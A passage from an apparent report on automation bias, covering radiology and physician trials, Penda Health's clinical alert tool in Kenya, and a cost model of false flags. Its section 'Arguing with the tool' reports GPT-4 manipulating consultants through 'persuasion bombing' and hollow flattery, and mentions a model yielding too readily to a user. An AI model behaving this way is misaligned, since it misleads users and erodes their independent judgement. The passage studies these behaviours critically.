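In an earlier experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested score on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed the scores came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten scores were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

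Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, ran a similar test on 20 radiology residents. The residents read descriptions of 15 invented breast cases rather than viewing images. Each description included an AI estimate of cancer risk, which was right for some residents and wrong for others, typically by about 41 percentage points. The residents then chose a next step, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan.

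| Readers | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

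Both experiments compare right advice with wrong advice, so the falls overstate the harm, since radiologists working without AI would probably have scored somewhere in between. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that the planted errors were also far more common than those of real systems. This could raise or lower the measured harm, because readers who often see wrong suggestions may become warier than they would be of a tool that is nearly always right.

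Experience protected the advanced residents from the AI's errors almost completely, but it protected the very experienced radiologists only in part. The advanced residents had an easier job in one respect, because the findings were already described in words and a low risk estimate looks odd beside a description of a suspicious lump. They rated their confidence in the wrong estimates at 1 out of 5. The early-stage residents rated theirs at 3, compared with 4 for the right estimates, so they seem to have had some doubts but followed many of the wrong estimates anyway. When the AI put the risk of a malignant case too low, only 48% of their recommendations were correct, compared with 92% when the estimate was right.

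### When the AI misses something

An AI tool can also mislead professionals by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the typical reader found 71% alone and 39% with the AI. On these cases the readers also looked at fewer points and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The study was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but it compared the same people with and without the tool.

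This is a particular problem with a candid tool. Because the tool often flags problems, the associate has a reason to assume that whatever it doesn't flag is fine, which she wouldn't have with a tool that never disagrees. She may then check the unflagged parts of the memo less carefully than she would have if she had worked alone.

Regular use of AI may make this worse. Sánchez also reports a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists, who look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found adenomas 28.4% of the time in the three months before their clinics introduced AI detection and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. The study had no comparison group, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some or all of the fall.

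### Doctors with a flawed chatbot

A language model gives its advice as an argument in prose, so a doctor cannot check it by glancing at a spot on an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of such advice with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors were given the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

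Doctors with the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Only half the cases in the flawed set contained errors, so if the errors didn't affect scores on the other half, the gap on the cases with errors was about 28 points. The doctors' leading diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones. Every participant had taken the training, so the trial can't show whether it helped, but it didn't stop the errors from lowering scores.

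A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used a similar design with 72 trained doctors and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests, and a numerical rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The researchers produced these ratings and colours by averaging assessments from three other kinds of language model. The second group scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. Because the researchers inserted the errors, the trial measures how doctors respond to bad advice, not how often ChatGPT-5.1 gives it.

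Evidence from live care is more reassuring, up to a point. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at two hospitals in western China with 111 specialists and 2,069 patients. About two thirds of the patients talked to a chatbot before their appointment. It took their history, suggested diagnoses and tests, and wrote a report for the specialist. A program trained to distinguish the specialists' notes on these patients from their notes on the other patients did no better than chance. Tao and colleagues also detected no differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans.

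Tao and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the specialists were not simply adopting the chatbot's content. But nobody planted errors in this trial, and the chatbot's reports matched the specialists' diagnoses in about two thirds of cases. The two disagreed in fewer than 6%, and in the rest the specialist had left that part of the notes blank. The specialists spent about 15 seconds on each report. They may have judged every patient independently or accepted reports that were mostly right, and their notes would look much the same either way.

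### Rejecting good advice and accepting bad

Doctors can do much worse with a chatbot that is wrong and only slightly better with one that is right. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. Doctors with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest that some doctors dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test this.

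A single kind of doctor could explain both results. Suppose a doctor can't tell the AI's correct contradictions from its wrong ones and accepts 30% of each. She rejects 70% of the correct ones, which looks like stubbornness, and accepts 30% of the wrong ones, which looks like automation bias. Urging her to trust the tool more would make her accept more of both, and warning her against it would make her accept fewer of both. She needs a way to tell which contradictions are correct.

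Wrong advice can also mislead professionals when it comes from a person. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was credited to an AI or to a human expert.

### Judging first, confidence and the cost of checking

Professionals may be harder to mislead if they reach their own conclusion before seeing the AI's. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of X-ray reading, participants judged each image before seeing the AI's verdict. Their accuracy then rose by 13.4 points where the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points where it was wrong. The gap between right and wrong advice was about 18 points, compared with 37 to 60 points in the mammogram experiment. The images and readers were different, so judging first may not explain much of the difference. Students in the X-ray study gained about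 as much as everyone else from right advice (13.0 points) but lost 9.6 points from wrong advice.

An associate who gets AI flags on a finished memo has already committed to her own view, which helps protect her when the AI is wrong. If the AI drafts the memo, she sees its reading before forming her own. Committing first could also make her dismiss correct flags, but the readers in the X-ray study still gained a lot from the AI when it was right.

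Confidence is a less reliable defence. Kovach and colleagues found that people give AI less weight the surer they are of themselves, so they discount correct flags as well as false ones. Confidence therefore helps only people who are surer when they are right. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues acknowledge that they measured accuracy and not reasoning, so they cannot say whether the advanced residents reconsidered the wrong estimates carefully or simply dismissed them. A resident who dismisses all AI advice will do well in an experiment where the advice is wrong, but badly in one where it is right.

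General warnings about the AI seem to help little. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, cites a study of chest X-rays in which clinicians, experts included, followed wrong advice even after researchers had told them the system was unreliable. A warning that applies equally to every answer doesn't help the user decide which ones to doubt. The traffic lights in the 2026 trial instead rated each recommendation separately. After the mammogram study, Dratsch similarly proposed showing the probability of each output, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). The traffic-light group also received the general accuracy figure, however, so the case-by-case ratings may not explain all of the benefit.

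How hard AI's output is to check may matter most. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical training, cite evidence that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Sánchez offers this as a possible reason why AI helps in screening but not in open-ended diagnosis. A doctor can look at a spot that software marks on an image, but checking a chatbot's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The mammogram experiment is consistent with this even though it used images, because the radiologists received a score rather than a marked spot and so had nothing in particular to look at.

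Time pressure makes it harder to check AI's answers, and van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, cites reviews that found automation bias more common when time is short. Explaining the AI's answer does not reliably help, and Liu and colleagues report that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

### What false flags do to the model

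The single-case model treated a false flag as wasted time. Let g be the chance that a false flag makes the professional give up a correct judgement. The added loss per case is:

(1−e)·f·g·L

Here (1−e)·f is the average number of false flags per case, 0.095 in the original example. If g is 10% and each new error costs $10,000, false flags add $95 of loss per case, while correct flags save $150. The flags increase total losses once g exceeds about 16% (150/950).

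Without the new term, cutting the false-flag rate from 10% to 2% was worth less than $4 a case to the firm. With g at 10%, the same cut raises the firm's gain from the candid tool from $26.75 to $76.15 a case, and the professional goes from losing $9.75 a case to gaining $1.65. Both therefore have good reason to press the vendor for fewer false flags, although only the professional is interrupted by them.

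The threshold also depends on how well she can tell correct flags from false ones. In the original example there are 95 false flags for every 30 correct ones, so the tool reduces total losses only if she is more than three times as likely to act on a correct flag as on a false one. If there were 19 false flags instead of 95, she could obey every flag and still correct more errors (30) than she made (19). For the more skilled colleague, who is wrong in 1% of cases, the tool does harm once she gives in to about 3% of false flags. She probably gives in less often than others, as the advanced residents did, but 3% is a low limit.

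The value of g in practice is uncertain, but the X-ray study gives a lower bound. Accuracy fell by a net 4.8 points, so participants gave up at least 4.8% of their correct judgements when the AI contradicted them, and the students gave up at least 9.6%. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites an older study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. Some of them may have had no firm view of their own to give up, so 25% is probably too high for g. These figures fall on both sides of 16%, so a candid tool with many false flags could plausibly do harm overall.

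The model's threshold would be higher if an error caused by a false flag did less harm than one the tool would have caught, which might be the case. A memo that wrongly warns of a termination right may add a few days of negotiation, while a missed right may lose the client the contract. If the errors caused by false flags did half as much harm, the threshold would double to about 32%. The threshold would be lower if professionals paid less attention when the tool raised nothing. That happens in 875 of every 1,000 cases, and one added error in every 100 of those would mean almost nine more errors. Together with the nine or ten caused by false flags when g is 10%, that exceeds the 15 errors the tool corrects.

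### Arguing with the tool

A radiologist can only accept or reject an alert, but a consultant can argue with a chatbot. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study in which researchers at MIT, Harvard and the University of Warwick followed 72 employees of Boston Consulting Group (BCG) as they tried to check GPT-4's work. The consultants had to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts, about 60 per consultant, and sorted GPT-4's replies by the kind of persuasion they contained.

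When a consultant questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 typically kept it and added more supporting statistics. If the consultant persisted, GPT-4 apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but gave the same recommendation. Under further questioning, it used an even wider mix of appeals, to its own credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the volume of unrequested data and analysis could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own expert judgement.

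Some of these replies were sycophantic in tone but kept to the original answer. One told the consultant "You are correct in your assessment". Another apologised for the confusion and then suggested that the consultant had failed to supply the financial data. A tool that replies this way is not candid, even though it does not change its answer to please the user, because it offers superficial agreement while resisting the reconsideration that might have exposed a mistake.

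The task seems to come from a wider experiment with more than 750 BCG consultants. BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's research arm, reports that those who used GPT-4 for business problem-solving performed 23% worse than those without it, and that even participants whom researchers had warned about wrong answers did not challenge them. The size of the persuasion study is less clear, because *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) lists 244 consultants, and the 72 may be those who tried to check the output.

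Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education, objects that the researchers studied a model from 2023 and that their task may not have a correct answer. If it doesn't, GPT-4 may have been defending a reasonable position, as a student might against a professor. He also thinks that a model asked to validate its answer will argue for it, because that is how people respond. This objection has some merit, since many of the consultants' prompts asked for clarification or justification, and a reply to "why this brand?" ought to contain reasons. Walsh's account also describes how GPT-4 replied but not how often the consultants gave in. Performance fell 23% with GPT-4, but many of the consultants may have accepted its first answer without any argument.

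Newer models may fail differently from older ones. The doctors in the ChatGPT-5.1 trial received recommendations that the researchers had prepared, so their results don't show how that model responds to a challenge. The uninstructed model in Naveed and Fain's test conceded too easily to a simulated user, while GPT-4 in the BCG study conceded too rarely. A single product could do both, agreeing with a lawyer who insists on a mistake and disagreeing with one who has found the amendment.

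### When a tool should give way

A firm needs a tool that yields to a professional's objection only as far as the evidence warrants. Suppose the tool flags clause 14 of a contract and is 80% confident that it is a problem, which is odds of 4 to 1. The associate replies that she is sure the contract is fine. This is weak evidence, because lawyers say it almost as often when they are wrong as when they are right. If they are 1.25 times as likely to say it when they are right, the tool's confidence should fall only to about 76%. If she replies instead that an amendment deleted the clause, and lawyers are 20 times as likely to say that when they are right, it should fall to about 17%. These ratios are invented, but they show why dropping the flag after both replies is as much a fault as keeping it after both.

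Before buying a tool, the firm can test whether it changes its answers in response to evidence but not to insistence. Using old memos whose correct answers are known, staff would challenge the tool's correct flags only by insisting they are wrong, and its false flags by showing it the document that refutes them. The tool should rarely change its answer in the first test and nearly always in the second. The firm needs both tests, because a tool that never changes its answer would pass the first and one that always does would pass the second. The firm could also record how staff respond, since a false flag that the tool does not withdraw does harm only if somebody believes it.

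The firm can also arrange checks that don't rely on the tool to acknowledge its errors. The BCG study recommends using a separate AI model to criticise the main one's output. The traffic lights in the 2026 trial were similar, since they came from other models, and the doctors who saw them did better. The study also recommends checking facts outside the chat. In the associate's case, that means searching the contract file for the amendment, because asking the assistant whether it is sure may only produce a longer argument.

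## Clinic trials of AI that checks clinicians' decisions

Most of the experiments described so far lasted an hour or two and did not involve the participants' employers. A firm that installs a candid tool faces its staff's reaction for years, but it can also try to change that reaction. Penda Health, the Kenyan chain of clinics that tracks ignored alerts, has tried to do so, and researchers have tested its tool in two large studies.

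Penda has 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, which are open day and night and see more than 1,000 patients a day. Clinical officers run most consultations. They train for three years, spend a fourth as supervised interns, and then treat patients of all ages for almost any condition, often with no senior colleague to ask. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company built AI Consult, a tool that reads an officer's notes during a visit and comments on them.

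### The version that waited for a request

In the first version, which Penda introduced in February 2024, an officer clicked a button during the visit and chose what she wanted feedback on, such as her notes or her treatment plan. Penda's quality team audited 100 random cases and scored the feedback from 1 (harmful) to 5 (outstanding). The feedback scored a 4 or 5 in 85 cases and a neutral 3 in 14, and one case had too few notes to judge.

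Officers used the tool in only about 60% of visits. The audit also found many cases in which an officer received correct, usable advice and did not act on it.

A tool that works on request is also least likely to catch the mistakes people make when they feel sure, because they tend to ask for a second opinion when they already have doubts.

### An alert on every visit

The second version, from January 2025, ran on every visit. Whenever an officer finished part of the record, such as the diagnosis, and moved on, the software sent the notes so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returned a colour, a reason and a suggestion. Green meant no concerns and appeared as a tick. Yellow appeared as a bell that the officer could open or ignore. Red meant serious concerns and opened a pop-up that she had to acknowledge before continuing, though she could still leave her decision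 unchanged.

Much of Penda's design work went into making each flag less of a burden on the officer. Penda considered running the check only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable taking it back, so Penda ran the check earlier. It also used a less capable model to get faster answers, and rewrote the software to return replies in under three seconds on average.

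Penda also set a more lenient threshold for red alerts, which early on had appeared too often for gaps in the patient's history. Korom and colleagues accept that the missing details were reasonable to ask for, but acting on every alert would have changed the officers' way of working too much. Missing vital signs, such as temperature, still triggered a red alert.

Penda also removed some plainly unhelpful flags, such as alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children, which its clinics do not routinely take (OpenAI, *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health*, 2025). Removing those alerts did not make the tool less candid. With the patient histories, though, Penda chose to have the tool flag fewer real omissions so that staff would keep heeding it.

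A more lenient tool can be better even for a firm that cares only about errors, if the professional heeds more of its flags. In the single-case model, the tool flags 60% of errors and the professional heeds half the flags, so she corrects 30% of her errors. If a more lenient tool flagged only 45%, she would correct more than 30% as long as she heeded more than two thirds of its correct flags.

### The hidden log

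On 30 January 2025 Penda gave the tool to a random half of the officers in each clinic. In the end, 57 officers had the tool and 49 worked without it. For the second group the software ran in "shadow mode", which sent their notes to the same model and stored the replies without showing them to the officers. Penda could therefore see how often these officers would have received a red alert, and how often they fixed the problem unprompted.

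Its main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last response on any part of the record was still red. A high rate could mean that officers never saw the alerts, did not read them, or read them and disagreed.

The rate started at 35–40% in both groups. Over the first month, the officers who saw the alerts did only slightly better than those who did not, even though staff had to acknowledge a pop-up. Penda reviewed the red alerts and thought they were generally sound.

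Some of this had causes other than a dislike of correction. According to OpenAI, officers often ignored red alerts because they did not know how much the colour mattered. The system was also slow at busy times, and some officers wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine, so the advice came too late.

Two patients died during the rollout in cases where the tool had raised red alerts. One, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, saw an officer in the shadow group, so the tool logged its alerts calling for closer examination of the heart and lungs but did not show them. The other, a baby with fever, vomiting and low oxygen, saw an officer who had the tool. Its alerts recommended oxygen, but Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the officer saw them, because red alerts did not always appear on screen and Penda was not yet recording whether officers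 acknowledged alerts. Logs like these could also become evidence in a lawsuit.

### Coaching and rankings

From 1 March, Penda's managers worked to change how staff responded. They appointed a respected officer in each clinic as a "peer champion", who explained the tool's strengths and limits and coached colleagues every week. Training sessions covered real cases in which an officer had acted on a red alert, and coaches taught officers to write their notes during the visit. Penda also sent each officer with the tool their own left-in-red rate and showed them which tenth of their colleagues they ranked in. Many were surprised by their ranking. Korom and colleagues describe rewards in the form of recognition and mention no bonuses.

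The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% in the shadow group. Officers with the tool also made fewer mistakes for it to catch. The share of their visits in which the tool's first response to some part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35%, while the shadow group's share stayed at 45–50%.

These figures allow an estimate of how often officers acted on alerts. By the end of the study, about 35 of every 100 visits with the tool began with a red response and 20 ended with one, a drop of about 43%. In the shadow group, 45 to 50 of every 100 visits began with a red response and 40 ended with one, a drop of 11–20%, probably because officers fill in gaps as a visit goes on. The alerts therefore seem to have led officers to resolve between a quarter and a third of the red responses. The estimate is rough because a visit that begins green can turn red later.

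Management cannot be credited with all of the improvement, because while it was coaching staff, the officers were also getting used to a tool that had become faster and less prone to false alarms. Looser thresholds alone cannot explain the gap between the groups, because the same thresholds applied in shadow mode. Nobody randomly assigned the coaching and rankings, so their separate effect is unknown. They also did not work on everyone. Among the tenth of officers who left the most alerts unresolved, the share left unresolved crept back up towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that these officers had generally disengaged.

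Ranking people by unresolved alerts also treats every override as a failure, including the justified ones. Independent doctors who later reviewed a sample of the visits found an error in 46% of diagnoses and 68% of treatments left in red. They therefore accepted more than half of those diagnoses. One officer complained that the tool gave red alerts for injections even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. An officer could improve their ranking by dropping the injection or rewording the note until the alert went away.

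### Fewer errors in the notes

To see whether care improved, 108 doctors, 29 of them Kenyan, rated a random sample of 5,666 of the study's 39,849 visits. They did not know about the tool or which officers had it. From March onwards, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than officers without it. Based on Korom and colleagues' figures, about 29% of visits had diagnostic errors with the tool, compared with 35% without it, and about 49% had treatment errors, compared with 57%. In the first month, before the coaching, the reductions were 6% and 4%, small enough to be due to chance.

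These effects are large for an on-screen note, but there are reasons for caution. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the reviewing doctors and took part in the analysis. Of the 18 authors, ten worked for Penda and seven for OpenAI. Blinding the reviewers protects against some of the possible bias, but they agreed only moderately about which visits contained errors, and they judged the notes without seeing the patients. When GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, reviewed the notes instead of the doctors, it found a 22% reduction in treatment errors. Korom and colleagues suggest that officers may have learned to write notes that suit a language model, since one was already checking their work.

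Officers who had the tool also spent longer on visits, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 for the others. The gap was widest in visits with many alerts, which suggests that officers spent the extra time dealing with them.

The officers seemed happy with the tool. Of the 57 who had it, 36 answered an anonymous survey, and all of them said it improved their care. Three quarters called the improvement substantial. The 21 who did not answer may have been less keen. Officers could also rate any response with a thumbs up or down, and 94.5% of their ratings were positive. The survey took place after the coaching, but about 87% of ratings were positive even in the first two weeks, when officers were leaving many red alerts unresolved, so staff can evidently approve of a candid tool without doing what it suggests.

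The study found no clear benefit for patients. In follow-up calls eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those who had seen an officer with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 40% of patients answered the call. Patients' reports may also be a poor guide to the quality of care. In a further analysis, 7.9% of patients whose officer had prescribed inappropriate medicine went elsewhere for care, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate medicine. Korom and colleagues think that patients judge a visit partly by whether they get the medicine they feel they need. An officer who heeds an alert about an unnecessary antibiotic may therefore leave the patient less satisfied, and the clinic may lose a customer.

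### The randomised trial

Before the randomised trial appeared, Okumu (2026), an orthopaedic surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, pointed to two studies of the Kenyan tool that had different results (*Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*).

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, in *Nature Medicine* in summer 2026. They randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without the second version of the tool, then followed 9,347 of their patients for two weeks. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with the same symptoms, an unplanned transfer to more advanced care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians independently judged each possible case without knowing which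 officers had the tool, and a third decided if they disagreed. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical help with the tool but had no part in the research.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the AI tool and 2.0% of other patients. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results probably point in opposite directions because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics; one clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported the adjusted figure as a 23% decrease in failures and noted that it was not statistically significant. The raw rates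 give an increase of about 8%, which is no more reliable.

Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. It could rule out a benefit of that size but not a small one. Bilal Mateen, a senior author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

The officers' notes did improve. Expert reviewers rated 2,000 visits without knowing which had involved the tool, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan or the completeness of the notes were about 1.7 times as high with it. The earlier study also found better notes and no clear benefit to patients, so the two conflict less than you would think from their headlines.

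The trial also gives the best measure of what Penda's officers did with red alerts. The expert panel examined 1,000 of them and judged 92% of the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged 71.6% of these decisions unjustified. Officers ignored the advice entirely in only 232 cases, so they had followed at least some of it in at least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions. Many of them probably did one thing the alert recommended, such as ordering a test, and left out the rest.

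A firm would record that staff heeded 77% of alerts if it counted partial responses, and about 20% if it counted only full ones. In the model's original example, the firm gains once staff heed 3.5% of correct flags, so it gains at either rate. The professional gains only once staff heed 83%, which is above both rates.

Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives for officers to use the tool, so their trial lacked the special push of March 2025, which may have reduced the tool's effect. Penda still audited its officers and gave them feedback, as it did before the trial. The effect may also have been smaller because the trial started four days after the earlier rollout ended, in the same clinics. Some officers in the control group had probably used the tool for weeks and learned from it, which would make the groups more alike.

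*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), an earlier study led by Agweyu, suggests that good advice often fails to fix the problem. Officers fully removed the risk in their first notes in only 118 cases, or 8% of those reviewed. It also warns that clinicians took up harmful and beneficial advice at different rates, and calls for safeguards suited to local practice.

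### Why better notes may not mean healthier patients

Reviewers of the 2025 visits found treatment errors in more than half of the cases handled without the tool, yet only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure within two weeks. The two studies defined their measures differently, but the comparison suggests that most of these errors do little visible harm in the short run. Alastair Denniston, a co-author of the trial, said in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many patients in primary care have conditions that get better by themselves. In the model, L (the loss from an uncorrected error) would be close to zero for most errors and very large for a few.

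Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, described a case to NPR in which she thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert from the AI prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a sign of a possible heart defect and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the defect. He may need surgery. Neither a two-week follow-up nor a count of children who came back with the same cold would be likely to show the benefit of catching a defect like that.

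The tool cost about 4 cents a patient to run, or some $16,000 a year across Penda's 400,000 annual visits. Spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents a patient, but that saving goes to whoever pays for the medicine, which may be the patient or an insurer. Penda's clinics have their own pharmacies, so it may have lost some sales, and it had to pay for the coaching. A firm in this position might reasonably buy the tool for the better records and the rare serious error it catches, but the gain probably won't appear in its accounts.

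### A second opinion in Nigeria

Both Penda studies relied on experts reading notes to measure the quality of care. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested how far that method can be trusted. At two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers, who hold a three-year diploma and mostly provide basic care, saw 660 patients. For each patient, the worker did an examination, wrote a plan and then revised it after receiving a language model's comments. For ethical reasons, the workers did not treat the patients. A doctor at the clinic then examined and treated each patient independently, and later compared the worker's two plans without knowing which came first.

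The workers changed their prescriptions in 54% of cases, their diagnoses in 41% and the tests they ordered in 33%. They said the comments helped them provide better care in 95% of cases.

The doctors who had seen the patients found at least one error in 64% of the original plans and about 63% of the revised ones. The revised plans left out necessary medicine slightly less often but included more tests that the doctors thought useless. A separate panel of three academic doctors read the notes for 59 of the patients and found errors about 16 percentage points less often in the revised plans. The doctors who had seen those 59 patients did not detect a significant improvement.

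Abaluck and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to patients with high blood pressure. The language model prompted workers to address it, which the panel considered very important. The on-site doctors may have thought addressing it would not help with the problem that had brought the patient in, or they may have known less about long-term risks. It is not clear who was right. But the result is a reason to discount Penda's findings somewhat, because the Penda reviewers also saw only what officers wrote, and a tool that comments on notes will almost certainly improve the notes.

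Laboratory results supported the more sceptical view. After the model's comments, workers ordered 27 more anaemia tests and 15 more urinary infection tests, and one of each came back positive. They dropped 31 malaria tests, and one of those patients had malaria. The model's comment in that case was to make sure the malaria test was positive before giving treatment, but the worker removed the test and kept the malaria drug.

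### Telling good advice from bad

The language model made 3.8 recommendations per patient on average, and workers followed 34% of them. Abaluck and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the recommendations by whether following them would bring the worker's plan closer to the on-site doctor's or move it further away. The share followed in each group shows how often workers took helpful and unhelpful advice, with the doctor's plan as the standard.

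| Subject of the recommendation | Followed when it brought the plan closer to the doctor's | Followed when it moved the plan further away |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| All recommendations | 37% | 34% |

The overall gap is narrower than the gaps for prescriptions and advice because the total also includes comments on the patient's history and examination, which workers rarely followed, whether they were helpful or not.

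The workers could tell good advice from bad about what to say to a patient, and to some extent about medicines, but hardly at all about tests. On tests they were like the hypothetical doctor in the last section, so pressing them to comply, as Penda pressed its officers, would have made them follow more bad advice as well as more good. Pressure was less risky at Penda, where the panel thought only about 4% of the advice in red alerts was unsafe or inappropriate. A firm needs to know how many of its flags are right before it ranks staff on whether they heed them, and Penda did review its alerts first.

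After each patient, the Kano workers could report that the model had made an error, and they did so in 0.5% of cases. In a survey at the end of their time in the study, 56% of them said it had made errors. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that workers reported so few errors after seeing patients because each report required a written explanation. A firm that requires written reasons for each override may see few overrides for the same reason, and mistake this for agreement with the AI.

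### Whether senior professionals would respond in the same way

Njeri compares the tool to a superior who tells her where she could do better. She sees five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to consult, and values a check on her work, though she finds its recommendations helpful only about half the time. A consultant in a teaching hospital or a partner in a law firm may not want a tool that acts like a superior. Richard Riley, another of the trial's authors, told the University of Birmingham that researchers still need to test whether the results apply in richer countries, where standards are already high.

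The share of flags that are correct also depends on the professional's skill, as the model showed. Reviewers found a 35% rate of diagnostic error at Penda without the tool. If the professional in the original example were wrong that often, instead of in 5% of cases, 76% of the flags would be correct instead of 24%. She would then benefit overall once she heeded about 26% of the correct flags, instead of 83%. Penda and its officers may have wanted the same tool largely because the officers had so much to gain from it. A senior specialist using it would get more interruptions for each useful one.

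Senior people do not always ignore flags, however. Among the American radiologists described earlier, even the most senior quarter accepted about four in five of the AI tool's positive results. A law partner also shares in the firm's profits, so she bears more of the cost of an error than an associate does and may need less persuading to act on a flag.

Penda's management methods may be harder to transfer than the tool. Penda employs its clinical officers, keeps all their notes in one system and already audited their work, so it could tell each officer how they compared with colleagues. Few law firms would send partners a weekly score for how often they deferred to software. Some might score associates, but the choice of measure would matter a great deal. If the firm counted every unresolved flag, an associate who correctly dismissed the note about clause 14 because she knew about the amendment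 would rank below a colleague who rewrote a correct memo to clear the flag. It would be fairer to check a sample of overrides and count only the mistaken ones, but someone senior would have to read the contracts.

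## How pilots, satisfaction scores and usage figures shape what is bought and built

Penda ranked its staff on the alerts they ignored. A firm that cannot do this depends more on its staff's goodwill. It will probably let some of them try a tool before buying it, ask what they thought, and later check how much everyone uses it. At each step, the professionals' preferences can count for more than the errors the tool prevents.

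### Pilots and surveys

Charles Russell Speechlys, a London law firm, compared five AI products by having 46 lawyers, from trainees to partners, give each one the same tasks over two weeks. The tasks came from real but non-confidential work and matched the firm's main uses of AI, such as answering legal queries and summarising documents, according to Legal Futures' *City firm outlines how it chose AI after head-to-head challenge*. The firm chose Harvey, according to Artificial Lawyer's *CRS -> Harvey; Dentons -> Legora; DLA -> Newcode* (2025). BCLP, an international law firm, chose Harvey's rival Legora after a pilot of several months. Artificial Lawyer's *Market Share Battle Continues as BCLP Picks Legora* (2025) reports that BCLP found significant improvements in "efficiency, accuracy, and overall satisfaction" among its lawyers.

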